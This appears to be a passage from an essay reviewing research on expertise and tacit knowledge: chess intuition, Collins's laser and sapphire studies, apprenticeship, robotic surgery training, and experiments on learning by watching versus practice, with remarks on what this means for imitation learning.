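The easy positions fit the Dreyfus account fairly well, since the stronger players usually kept their first idea. In the difficult positions, they dropped it almost four times out of five. But Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) point out in *Intuition in chess* that players commonly spend a couple of minutes getting their bearings before they propose a move, so the first move may not be pure intuition. If some thinking went into it, the experiment understates how much thinking helped.

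Studies of fast chess support intuition less than they once seemed to. Burns found that players' rankings in five-minute games accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in their rankings at normal speed, but rankings can stay the same even if everyone plays worse. Calderwood and colleagues found that three masters kept up the quality of their moves in fast games, while three weaker players did not. However, they measured quality by one expert's opinion, and his ratings did not distinguish the masters from the weaker players even in slow games. Gobet himself, with Herbert Simon, had used Garry Kasparov's results against several strong opponents at once to argue that fast recognition is important. Kasparov's performance rating in those games was 2646, compared with his usual 2750. Gobet and Simon considered the drop small, but it would have moved him from first in the world to about 60th.

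Vidulich and Tsang compared the same 20 grandmasters in standard games (about three minutes a move) and blitz games (7.5 seconds a move) at one Dutch tournament. A chess program measured how far each move fell short of the best available move, in units worth roughly a pawn. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 in standard games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz. Dreyfus was right that masters play well at ten seconds a move, but wrong to infer that calculation hardly matters to them. However, blitz players also have less time to look at the board, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss came from having less time to calculate.

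Their other study used 11 world championship matches among seven players, all of them champions at some point. From the sixth move to the 45th, players spent at least a minute on about two-thirds or more of their moves. Moves played in under a minute were generally better than slower ones, presumably because players moved quickly when the choice was easy. The exception came just before the 40th move, when quick moves became much worse. Players had to complete 40 moves in their first 150 minutes. Champions can evidently tell when it is safe to move at once, and they play worse when time pressure forces them to. One limitation of the study is that players can think during their opponent's turn, so some "instant" moves may result from long calculation.

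Dreyfus and Rousse could accept much of this. In the book's account, experts can deliberate when time permits and outcomes are crucial, as in a world championship game. But "normally" then excludes most of a serious chess game, which is the kind of performance people have in mind when they call someone a chess expert.

### Chunks and templates

Simon's rival account also treats experts as intuitive, but it explains their intuition as the recognition of small familiar patterns. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) tested a master, an intermediate player and a novice on two tasks. The players copied a position in plain view and, in a task borrowed from de Groot, rebuilt one from memory after seeing it for five seconds. The master correctly replaced about 16 pieces from a typical middle-game position, the intermediate player eight and the novice four. When the pieces were scattered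 at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Later experiments mostly found that strong players keep a small advantage even with random positions, but the main result stands. Masters remember chess positions well because of their knowledge of chess rather than an exceptional memory.

Chase and Simon used players' glances at the board and the pauses in their reconstructions to find where one group of remembered pieces, or chunk, ended and the next began. A master holds only a few items in mind at once, like anyone else, but each item is a whole group of pieces. Simon and Chase estimated that masters know 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns. Over years of play, masters come to link a pattern to a move that is often good when it appears, so seeing the pattern brings the move to mind. They still search ahead, and they recognize patterns in the positions they imagine as well as in the one on the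 board.

The Dreyfus brothers objected that a board contains several chunks, each suggesting its own move, and that Simon did not explain how a player chooses among them. They held that the expert stores the position as "an unanalyzable whole." Simon's theory had other difficulties, because the chunks seemed too small to carry a strategic idea and masters memorized positions faster than it allowed. *Expert Chess Memory* repeated the 1973 study and found that its masters used substantially larger chunks.

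Gobet and Simon therefore proposed template theory. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core, such as the pawns and pieces typical of one opening, and slots for details that vary from game to game. Their computer program CHREST builds templates by moving a simulated eye over positions from master games. It takes eight seconds to learn a new chunk but only a quarter of a second to fill a slot in an existing template, which is how it accounts for masters' fast memorizing. Its eye rests on each spot for 272 milliseconds on average, compared with 260 for human masters. Gobet and Chassy extended the theory by proposing that chunks also become attached to emotions, so that a dangerous pattern draws the player's attention before any analysis. This is close to Stuart Dreyfus's view.

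A related program, CHUMP, chooses moves purely by recognition. It links patterns of pieces to the moves that masters played, and when the patterns it recognizes are linked to different moves, it in effect takes a vote. This supplies the missing mechanism and is also a simple form of behavior cloning. CHUMP played badly, which Gobet and Chassy attribute to its inability to look ahead. But they also say that it learned only a small part of what experts know, so its failure is weak evidence about what copying masters' moves could achieve.

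Chassy and colleagues, including Gobet, later tested the two accounts against each other. They showed 63 players, 17 of them world-class, 56 positions for five seconds each. The players judged who stood better on a seven-point scale, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. The average error was 1.58 points for the weakest group, who were already candidate masters, and 1.17 for the world-class players. Players' chess ratings accounted for 44% of the variation in error. Five seconds is too short even to count the pieces, so this is good evidence that stronger players have a better immediate sense of the whole board.

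The result also shows how rough that sense can be. The set contained equally many positions at each of the seven levels, so answering "equal" every time would have given an average error of about 1.71, only slightly worse than the candidate masters' average.

Errors were larger for boards with about 25 pieces than for boards with about 16. Chassy and colleagues interpret this as refuting Dreyfus, because assembling chunks takes longer on a crowded board and seeing the whole board at once should not. This inference is weaker than they suggest, because crowded positions vary more, so a player who matched whole positions to past ones would also have fewer close matches. The experiment does show that expert intuition gets worse in a predictable way as the situation gets more complicated.

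### Automatic and deliberate control together

The philosophers Wayne Christensen and John Sutton and the psychologist Doris McIlwain argue that nearly all skilled action mixes automatic and deliberate control. Automatic processes handle much of the execution, while deliberate control guides strategy and increases as the task gets harder. On this view, experts use some deliberate control even when all is going well, whereas in the Dreyfus model they think mainly when something is strange or important.

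Experienced surgeons seem to think more deliberately when an operation becomes difficult. Vidulich and Tsang describe research by Moulton and colleagues, who saw experienced surgeons slow down at a difficult step, turn off the music and ask the team to stop talking. Deliberate thinking need not slow people down in an emergency. Cohen-Hatton and Honey trained fire commanders to consider goals, consequences and risks. The commanders became more likely to form a plan before acting, and they reacted to unexpected events as quickly as before.

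Knowing when to think longer appears to be part of chess skill. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analyzed more than 12 million online games. For each position, they had a chess engine pick a move after a very shallow search and again after a deep one, and measured how much the deeper search improved the chance of winning. Players took longer in positions where the improvement was larger. In ten-minute games, they spent nearly seven seconds longer on moves where deep search added 40 percentage points than on moves where it added nothing. The link was modestly stronger among better players.

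The players can't have known in advance what the deeper search would reveal, so something about the position must have prompted them to stop and look. That resembles the uneasy feeling that Rousse and Dreyfus describe in experts who are about to reconsider. It also matters for imitation, because a list of a grandmaster's moves doesn't show which came at once and which took ten minutes unless someone also records the time spent on each.

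### When intuition deserves trust

Chess is a good place to find sound intuition, because the rules never change and bad moves tend to lose. Many professions are different. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, and Klein spent his admiring how well firefighters make them. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out to explore their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Like Simon, they treat skilled intuition as recognition. A person can develop it only if two conditions hold:

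1. The environment is regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next or to how an action will turn out.
2. The person has had a proper chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Fire commanders meet both conditions fairly well. Klein and colleagues found that commanders usually thought of only one option, imagined carrying it out, and adjusted or dropped it if it seemed likely to fail. Nurses who care for premature babies can sometimes spot an infection before a blood test detects it. These nurses could not at first explain how, but interviewers identified the cues by going through specific cases with them, and some of the cues were missing from the medical literature. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an expert's intuition cannot be broken down into parts.

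Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters fail the first condition. Philip Tetlock found that the long-term forecasts of highly experienced political experts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. More practice would not have helped the experts, because there was too little regularity to learn.

In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Anyone who chose an expert to copy based on the accuracy of their predictions would have picked him.

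Neither the Dreyfus stages nor the chess experiments help much with that choice. An absorbed, fluent performer who feels no need to calculate may be an expert, or may have spent 20 years in a field where nobody can learn to do well. Kahneman and Klein warn against relying on the performer's confidence, because people can't tell from the inside whether an intuition is skilled or merely lucky or biased. They recommend examining the environment and the person's history of learning it. For a designer of a machine that learns by imitation, this means asking how quickly and clearly the demonstrators learned of their own mistakes before asking how many demonstrations they can provide.

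A model that imitates a person can also make more accurate judgments than that person. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a simple statistical formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people judge the same case differently on different days and a formula does not. This is a simple case of behavior cloning, with 11 test scores as the situation and a diagnosis as the action. But the formula still reproduces the clinician's consistent errors. When the outcomes are known, it may be better to fit the formula to them instead of to the clinicians' judgments.

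Expertise is also patchy, as the studies of nurses had suggested. Kahneman and Klein call such expertise "fractionated" and think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor may be excellent at checking accounts receivable and poor at sensing fraud, and may feel equally sure about both. The auditor's files would then be worth copying for accounts receivable but not for fraud, even though the auditor took the same care with both.

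## Field studies of how skills pass between practitioners

An expert's files, or a log of an expert's actions, help a learner only if they contain what the learner needs. Sociologists and anthropologists have studied this by starting with the learners. They compare people who picked up a skill at work with people who tried and failed, and ask what contact each had with someone who already had the skill.

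### Copying a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins began by studying the TEA laser, which physicists either could or could not get to work. A Canadian defense laboratory announced this gas laser early in 1970. It ran at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. Its inventors sent very short pulses of electricity across the gas, so that no arc had time to form. The equipment was cheap, and anyone who had built the simple version could build another in a few days.

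In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed their members at length. He later did the same at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain. Nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with the help of unpublished reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Mostly they visited and telephoned, but in four of the 12 links Collins mapped, someone had worked at the other laboratory for a time.

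Two of his interviewees had tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both attempts failed. These are only two anecdotes, but they suggest that the successful laboratories gained more from their contacts than just the facts that anyone could pass along.

A circuit diagram shows which parts of a laser to connect but not how far apart to put them. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes builders who had only a circuit diagram and naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from the capacitor to the top electrode was then so long that its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a working laser would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

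Instructions could also specify more precision than a laser needed. One source laboratory supplied equations for the curve of the electrodes, which gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found this machining impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the British laboratory that found the machining impossible could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbors.

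Even the people who had working lasers did not fully understand them. One developer told Collins that he had four theories of how the device worked and that they contradicted each other. Visitors could therefore examine a laser closely, even when nobody was hiding anything, and still miss details that mattered. Many went home, failed to build a working laser, and had to visit or phone again. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to work and gave up.

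Some gaps in the written accounts were deliberate, however. A member of the inventing laboratory said that an article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." British scientists who feared competition answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. So rivalry partly explains why the written sources failed, and their failure doesn't show that nobody could have written adequate instructions. A later article did include scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first phoned the article's writers to check the tolerances. Collins concedes that a new, experimental field probably suits his argument unusually well.

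Collins's method has an advantage over a questionnaire. Scientists often forget who gave them an idea, and may never notice that they have picked up a habit. Collins could check which laboratories had acquired the skill by whether their lasers worked, and then work back through their contacts.

### Silk thread and nose grease

The skill of measuring sapphire's quality factor, or Q, took far longer to spread. A material with a higher Q rings for longer after being struck, and designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material with a very high Q. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire was such a material, with values of up to 400 million. Nobody elsewhere could get above about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian results.

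To measure the quality factor (Q) of sapphire, an experimenter hangs a small cylinder of it in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and measures how fast the ringing fades. The procedure is easy to describe but hard to carry out accurately, because the thread, the clamp and the remaining air all drain energy from the crystal and make its Q look lower than it is.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how a group at Glasgow University learned to measure the Q of sapphire from Russian physicists. In the summer of 1998, some of the group spent a week in Moscow, and then one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group spent three weeks hanging it in 20 different ways without getting past about 20 million. When they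 told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after a week they measured a Q of over 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, which is good evidence that the Glasgow group had acquired the skill.

Much of what the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov was too mundane for a journal article. They had pumped air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. He took half as long and accepted a worse vacuum until the final measurement, so he could fit in more runs. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which made the thread and crystal less likely to vibrate together. Glasgow had used steel piano wire, while he used fine Chinese silk and greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or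 behind his ear. Some of the Glasgow physicists had the wrong skin for this, and their notebook came to include entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread." The group's leader thought the main thing they learned was patience. They would have accepted a figure after a morning of runs that agreed, whereas Checkhov made tiny changes for days before he believed one.

Some of these details were already in print. A book by the Russian group mentions that a fatty film, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal, though Collins points out that we have no vocabulary for exactly how much. A drawing in the same book shows a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic, and had no sign that the thread's length mattered. A more thorough record might not have helped, since it would also have contained more details that didn't matter.

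The visits combined demonstration, practice, feedback and explanation, so they don't show which of these helped the group succeed. In the week of the successful measurement, the group spent 90 hours around the apparatus. They watched Checkhov adjust it, made changes he suggested and saw whether the reading improved. They talked as they worked, though their leader recalled that they hardly needed words. The visits also convinced the group that the Russian results were genuine, which kept them going through months of failure, so some of their success may have come from persistence. Visits weren't the only way to succeed, since an Australian group mentioned in July 1999 that it had replicated the results independently, using tungsten wire.

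As a modest remedy, Collins proposes that experimenters report how many attempts their first success took and how many they typically need now. Anyone who records expert work for others to copy could do the same, because a learner who sees only the successful run can't tell whether to give up after three failures or after 100.

### What a complete recording could carry

In a later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds by what keeps people from putting it into words. Chicago Reference summarizes the first, relational tacit knowledge, as things that people could describe if someone made the effort. The long capacitor lead is an example. One sentence would have been enough to explain it, but nobody had mentioned it, because they were keeping secrets or did not know it was important. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book,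 Collins calls this category the key to telling the three apart. A complete recording could capture relational knowledge, since any photograph of a working laser would show the metal frame, but the learner would still have to guess that the frame matters more than details such as the color of the bench.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge of how to do things with our bodies that we cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. A film would leave out most of what the rider feels, but instruments could record the lean of the bicycle and the force on the handlebars many times a second. If Collins is right that people are just too slow to use the physics while riding, such a recording might contain what a fast enough machine needs, even though it would be useless to a child learning to ride. However, the recording would have to include enough wobbles and recoveries, which are rare when the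 rider is skilled.

Riding a bicycle in traffic requires balance and also collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society rather than to any one person. A cyclist has to know what drivers will expect, and that depends on local custom. Collins's other example is language. In a passage from the book quoted by the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010), he writes that individuals can only "borrow" such knowledge, because the community keeps changing it. A recording could capture the customs of one place and time, but even a complete one would go out of date. Collins adds that we don't know in detail how people acquire this knowledge, so it is hard to say what the recording would have to contain.

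### Small jobs at the edge of the work

While Collins's physicists already knew how to run a laboratory, *Situated Learning* (Lave and Wenger, 1991) describes newcomers who start out knowing almost nothing. They do small pieces of real work that the group needs, and take on larger ones over the years. The anthropologist Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger call this "legitimate peripheral participation."

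Lave studied tailors in Monrovia, Liberia, between 1973 and 1978. Their apprentices served five years on average and learned the steps of making a garment in reverse order. They began by attaching buttons and hemming cuffs, then learned to sew the pieces together, and only later learned to cut the cloth. This order kept beginners away from the most serious mistakes. Each step also prepared them for the next, because someone who has sewn many pairs of trousers can see why the tailor cuts the pieces as he does. Apprentices started on children's hats and underwear and finished with a formal suit. For each garment, they first watched and attempted a rough version, then practiced a whole step from beginning to end.

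In *Teaching, as Learning, in Practice*, Lave reports that about 250 masters and apprentices worked in the street she studied, and that at least 85% of those who began an apprenticeship finished it and stayed in the trade. She concludes that learning does not depend on teaching, since the masters did little that looked like instruction. Lave had no comparison group, so the high completion rate may be due to the order of the tasks, the years of watching, or the fact that very poor young men needed a trade.

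The anthropologist Brigitte Jordan studied Yucatec Maya midwives, whose training begins with years of watching. The daughter or granddaughter of a midwife sits in the corner during massages, hears about difficult cases and runs errands. After she has had a child herself, she may help to support a woman in labor, and later she may take over some of the massages. She rarely asks questions. By the time she decides to become a midwife, she has seen much of the work and done quite a lot of it, and she could not say whether watching or doing taught her more.

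Lave and Wenger also describe an apprenticeship that failed. In some American supermarkets, apprentice butchers worked at a wrapping machine from which they could not see the experienced men cut meat. An apprentice who handled the machine well might stay there for years. One was afraid to go into the back room because everyone there knew so much and he knew nothing. Apprentices in poor neighborhoods had more chances to cut, presumably because mistakes cost less there. Like the tailors' apprentices, those at the wrapping machine did real work at the edge of the trade, but theirs did not lead to cutting meat. Since they could neither watch the cutting nor practice it, we can't tell from their case which lack hurt them more.

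### Surgeons who watched

Robotic surgery comes closer to separating watching from practicing, because trainees could still see the operation but lost most of their practice. Matthew Beane, then at MIT, spent two years comparing robotic with traditional open surgery at five hospitals. His article *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) reports a total of 94 operations lasting 478 hours. He then interviewed senior surgeons at 13 other leading teaching hospitals, along with trainees whom those surgeons considered either high-performing or average.

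In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs a resident's hands in the patient for most of the work. With the da Vinci, the robot that Beane studied, one surgeon controls all four arms from a console about 15 feet away. In *Young surgeons are learning robotic surgery in the shadows* (2018), Beane writes that residents either stood at the bedside, suctioning smoke and fluid, or watched from a second console. Senior surgeons had good reasons not to hand over the controls. *Beyond safety* (Beane, 2015) describes an expert who removed lymph nodes in ten minutes and a resident who struggled for 40 minutes to do the same.

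Beane estimates in that article that residents got 10 to 20 times less operating time in robotic surgery than in open surgery, and that adding the second console made no notable difference. Beane (2020), in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, gives the example of a resident who would be lucky to operate for 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure. According to Courtney Green, a surgery researcher in San Francisco, another study found that residents took part in 70% of robotic cases but sat at the operating console only 21% of the time.

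Most of the residents struggled to learn robotic surgery, though all could legally perform it when they finished their training. A senior surgeon told Beane that new graduates from top programs "can't do it," and added, "Watching a movie doesn't make you an actor." Surgeons often corrected residents at the console in front of everyone, and kept taking back control. A resident who makes a mistake in open surgery usually keeps working, but one who has to give up the robot's controls can only sit and think about it. Frequent feedback evidently did not make up for having so few chances to apply it.

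The robot changed what these residents could perceive as well as how much they did. The article *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* notes that residents who hold tissue back during an open operation learn how the surgeon's pulling affects the area they are working on. They lose this at a screen, much as the drivers in Xu's simulator lost the forces they were used to feeling.

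*Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2018) describes three ways in which a minority of residents did become skilled at robotic surgery, all of which hospitals neither approved nor punished. Some residents specialized in robotics very early, often starting in medical school, and neglected their general training to get access to the robot. Some practiced with simulators and videos. Others operated with little supervision, near the limit of their ability. They either worked under star surgeons who were running several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part, or rotated to hospitals with less experience of robots, where the staff took them for experts.

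The videos are the closest the study comes to learning from demonstrations alone. One resident told Beane that he had watched a one-hour recording perhaps 200 times. According to Beane, surgeons often published a video because the operation was a model of its kind, so the recording showed nothing going wrong. Even the best surgeons sometimes nick a small blood vessel, seal it and move on, but a trainee who studies only flawless operations never sees how they recover. A machine that learns only from an expert's smoothest runs has the same gap in its data. Some residents made better use of recordings by annotating them, which forced them to classify the phases of an operation, the kinds of failure and the surgeon's responses to surprises.

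Beane's comparison shows that a training system that had worked for open surgery stopped working for most residents once they had little to do. Researchers could hardly have staged that change as an experiment at 18 hospitals. The comparison is weaker evidence that extra practice made the successful residents skilled, because senior surgeons gave more console time to residents who could already operate well. Some of the successful residents may have been more talented or more determined, and watching the same operation 200 times certainly takes determination. To measure what practice itself adds, researchers would have to randomly assign residents to operate or watch.

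## Experiments comparing watching with practice and feedback

Psychologists can randomly assign people to practise or only watch skills such as darts, dance steps and computer games, where a poor attempt harms nobody. Hospitals can hardly do this with trainee surgeons. In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) ran six experiments with 2,225 people to test what happens when people watch a skill repeatedly without trying it. They also surveyed 500 people, 72% of whom chose watching others as the most effective help in learning a new skill, ahead of written or spoken instructions.

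### Feeling ready after watching

In the first experiment, 1,003 people imagined getting one chance to pull a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. They rated their chances from 1 (certain to fail) to 7 (certain to succeed). Those who had seen a five-second video of the trick once gave an average rating of 3.12, and those who had seen it 20 times gave 3.91. Ratings hardly changed when people read instructions for a minute instead of five seconds, or when they waited for a minute.

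Kardas and O'Brien then compared people's confidence with their performance. In the darts experiment, people watched someone hit the bull's-eye, either once or 20 times. Some then predicted their score for a single dart, while others threw one. In two further experiments, each person predicted their performance and then made a single attempt. In one, they moonwalked for a camera, and 100 raters scored the recordings. In the other, they traced a maze on a track pad that reversed their finger movements.

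| Task | Predicted after 1 viewing | Predicted after 20 viewings | Actual after 1 viewing | Actual after 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts (0 to 100 points) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk (rated 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Maze (percent match) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

After 20 viewings, people expected to do better at all three tasks, but they did not do significantly better at any of them. A small gain is still possible. For darts, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) allows a gain of up to about five points, but viewers had expected about nine. In the other two tasks, the interval also excludes a gain as large as viewers expected.

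Kardas and O'Brien used their last two experiments to look for the source of this confidence. In one, they cropped the tablecloth video to hide the performer's hands. People who saw it 20 times did not feel they had learned significantly more than people who saw it once, so seeing the trick succeed was evidently not enough to make them confident. In the other, visitors to a Chicago museum watched someone juggle three bowling pins 20 times and rated how much they had learned. Some then held the pins for a minute, without juggling, and their average rating fell from 3.06 to 2.23 out of 7. Ratings barely changed among visitors who instead wrote out the juggler's steps or read the size and weight of the pins.

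Kardas and O'Brien conclude that viewers learn what the steps look like but not how they feel. The juggling experiment supports the claim about feeling, because holding a pin had an effect, while reading that it weighs 3.5 pounds did not. The evidence that viewers learn the steps is weaker because it comes from their own ratings. The experiments did not score how well viewers could describe what they had seen.

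All these people had watched at least once, so the experiments cannot show that a first viewing teaches nothing. Everyone who performed had just one attempt, straight after watching, and Kardas and O'Brien accept that people who have watched more might learn faster once they start to practice. The experiments do show that people who have only watched are poor judges of whether they are ready, much as Kahneman and Klein found that experts cannot tell from their own confidence whether an intuition is sound.

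### Learning to reach by watching

Other experiments show that people can learn part of a movement by watching, even a part they cannot see. Mattar and Gribble (2005), in *Motor Learning by Observing*, had people move a cursor to targets using the handle of a robot arm. The robot pushed on the hand as it moved, which curved reaches that should have been straight. With practice, people learn to push back and their reaches straighten.

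Three groups of 12 people had to reach against a clockwise push. Beforehand, one group watched a video of someone learning to cope with the same push, another watched someone learning to cope with a counterclockwise push, and the third rested. At first, the reaches of people who had watched the same push were 23% less curved than those of people who had rested, while the reaches of people who had watched the opposite push were 18% more curved.

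The second figure shows that people learned something about the direction of the push by watching, because being more alert or more familiar with the equipment would not have made anyone worse. Another group, which watched someone struggle with a push that varied at random, did not benefit significantly.

Mattar and Gribble also tested whether the watchers were consciously working out a plan. Adding numbers aloud while watching did not reduce the benefit, but watchers who moved their own arm in slow circles benefited only about half as much. When asked afterward whether the forces they had felt matched those in the video, watchers did no better than chance. Mattar and Gribble infer that watching engages the brain systems that control a person's own movements.

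*A systematic review of observational practice for adaptation of reaching movements* (Rudisch, Holzhauer and colleagues, 2024) covers 18 studies of this kind, with 1,029 young adults in total. In some studies a robot pushed the hand. In others the cursor moved at an angle to the hand, usually 30 degrees, so people had to aim to one side of the target. People who watched someone adapt made smaller errors than people who did not. The average difference was 1.71 standard deviations in the body of the review but 2.16 in its abstract. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another, so either figure is very large.

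Only three of the studies directly compared watchers with people who practiced. On average, those who practiced did better by 4.38 standard deviations, but the results are easier to interpret in degrees. In a study by Lei and colleagues, people who had rested were off by about 27 degrees, watchers by 20 and people who had practiced by 7. In a second study, the errors were about 23, 20 and 13 degrees. In both, watching produced roughly a third of the improvement that practice did. The third study found no difference between watchers and people who practiced. These comparisons are too few, and their results too different, to show in general how much practice a given amount of watching can replace.

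The rest of the evidence has weaknesses too. Rudisch and colleagues judged none of the 18 studies to be at low risk of bias, and two research groups produced 14 of them. Watching also seems less dependable in ordinary teaching. It brought no significant benefit in three of the 14 physical education comparisons described earlier (those on the shot put, tennis and volleyball).

### What changes when people practice

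People wearing goggles that shift their view to one side miss when they first point at an object, then correct the error over several attempts. When they take the goggles off, they miss in the opposite direction. Researchers take this aftereffect as a sign that practice has changed how the brain controls the arm, because it happens against the person's will.

In the studies with a rotated cursor, people who had practiced missed by about 8 to 20 degrees on average once the cursor returned to normal, while people who had watched missed by only 1 to 3 degrees. Watching had improved their aim while the cursor was rotated but left almost no aftereffect.

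Rudisch and colleagues explain this using two kinds of internal model, the brain's working knowledge of how the body and the world respond:

- An inverse model takes the movement a person wants and works out the muscle commands that will produce it.
- A forward model takes the commands and predicts what the person will see and feel, so that the brain can correct a movement while it is still going on.

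When a driver changes lanes, an inverse model would supply the turn of the wheel. A forward model would predict how the car should swing, which would let the driver notice if it swung too far. To correct a forward model, the brain has to compare the model's prediction with what the body then feels. A person who only watches sends no commands to the muscles and feels no result. Rudisch and colleagues therefore suggest that watching updates the inverse model but not the forward model.

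Another possible explanation is that watchers learn a rule, such as "aim to the left," and drop it when the cursor returns to normal. This is plausible for a rotated cursor, because people can see which way it has turned. It fits Mattar and Gribble's watchers less well, because they seemed unaware of what they had learned about the robot's push. But in the one study in the review that measured aftereffects with such a push, watchers also had almost none. So the lack of an aftereffect does not prove that people are following a conscious rule.

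These studies may also have missed small aftereffects in watchers, because none of them compared watchers with people who had done nothing. But in *Seeing Your Error Alters My Pointing*, Ronchi and colleagues (2011) found that after people watched an experimenter repeatedly point too far to the right, their own sense of straight ahead shifted to the left.

### When watching beats more practice

Having no aftereffect can help someone who has to learn two conflicting tasks. Larssen, Ong and Hodges (2012), in *Watch and Learn*, used two aiming tasks, the first with the cursor rotated 30 degrees clockwise and the second with it rotated 30 degrees counterclockwise. One group of eight people practiced both tasks, another eight watched both, another eight practiced the first and watched the second, and the last eight practiced the first and skipped the second.

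When everyone was tested again on the first task, the people who had practiced both tasks made the largest errors. Practicing the second task had apparently undone much of what they had learned from the first. On the second task, both groups of watchers did about as well as the people who had practiced it, and better than those who had skipped it.

The groups had only eight people each, so this does not establish that watching the second task was as good as practicing it. The tasks were also exact opposites, learned one straight after the other, which is close to the worst case for practice. People who had watched both tasks took 565 milliseconds to start moving on the second, compared with 413 for those who had practiced both. Larssen and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that watchers were working out where to aim. Such a delay would matter more when someone has to react quickly,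 as a driver does in a skid.

Demonstrations can also show people a better method than the one they are practicing. In *Observation of an expert model induces a skilled movement coordination pattern*, Friedman and Korman (2019) asked 60 people to move a stylus through a series of points, a task similar to handwriting. Beginners draw a straight line to each point and stop there. After many sessions of practice, people join the lines into smooth curves.

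Friedman and Korman trained one person for ten sessions and filmed that person's hand. Some of the beginners watched the film between their own attempts, while others made extra attempts instead. Those who saw the film soon began to draw curves, and their average time for the sequence fell from 2.00 to 1.38 seconds. They still had the new pattern the next day. Those who saw the film at a third of its normal speed learned the curves but did not become significantly faster. The beginners who made extra attempts did not improve significantly on either measure.

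Everyone who saw the film was also practicing, so the experiment shows that a demonstration can add to practice, but not that it can replace practice. Like the raised capacitor in Collins's study of lasers, the curve is easy to copy once seen, but a beginner working alone may take a long time to find it. Other skills may depend on something a film cannot show, such as how hard to push.

### Whether to watch experts or beginners

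In some tasks, watching a beginner is more useful than watching an expert. Brown, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Trial Order and Error Magnitude on Motor Learning by Observing*, showed people videos of someone reaching against a robot's push. People who saw only reaches with large errors learned more than those who saw only small errors or a mixture. In a separate experiment, people learned as much from seeing the reaches in random order as from seeing them in their original order, from poor to good.

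Large errors help because they make the robot's push visible. When a beginner's hand swerves, the viewer can see which way the robot is pushing and roughly how hard. An expert who pushes back with exactly the right force moves in a straight line, so the viewer can see neither the robot's push nor the expert's effort against it. Beane's surgical trainees had a similar problem with videos of flawless operations.

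Watching one mistaken lift can help people about as much as lifting the object once, as measured by how quickly they build up force. In *Observation of Both Skilled and Erroneous Object Lifting*, people sometimes watched someone else misjudge an object's changed weight before lifting it themselves. On their first lift, they built up force at about the same rate as on their second lift when they had watched nobody. Watching a skilled lift did not have this effect on the first attempt.

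Watching errors is less useful to someone who doesn't yet know what a correct performance looks like. In *Observing errors in a combination of error and correct models*, people learned to pinch with a force of 8 newtons, roughly what it takes to hold up an 800-gram weight. In one experiment, people who watched both right and wrong pinches came closer to the target than people who watched only right ones. In another, people who watched only wrong pinches did worse than people who watched only right ones. Brown and colleagues suggest that the people in their study already understood the goal, since everyone knows what a straight reach looks like, and that may be why they could learn from errors alone.

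Luc Proteau's group in Montreal reached a similar conclusion using a task with a precise rhythm. Participants had to knock down three small barriers and then hit a target, spending 300 milliseconds on each of the four segments. The group had found that people learned this rhythm better from a mixture of expert and novice performances than from either alone. Andrieux and Proteau (2016), in *Observational Learning*, then asked whether it helps to know in advance how good a performance will be.

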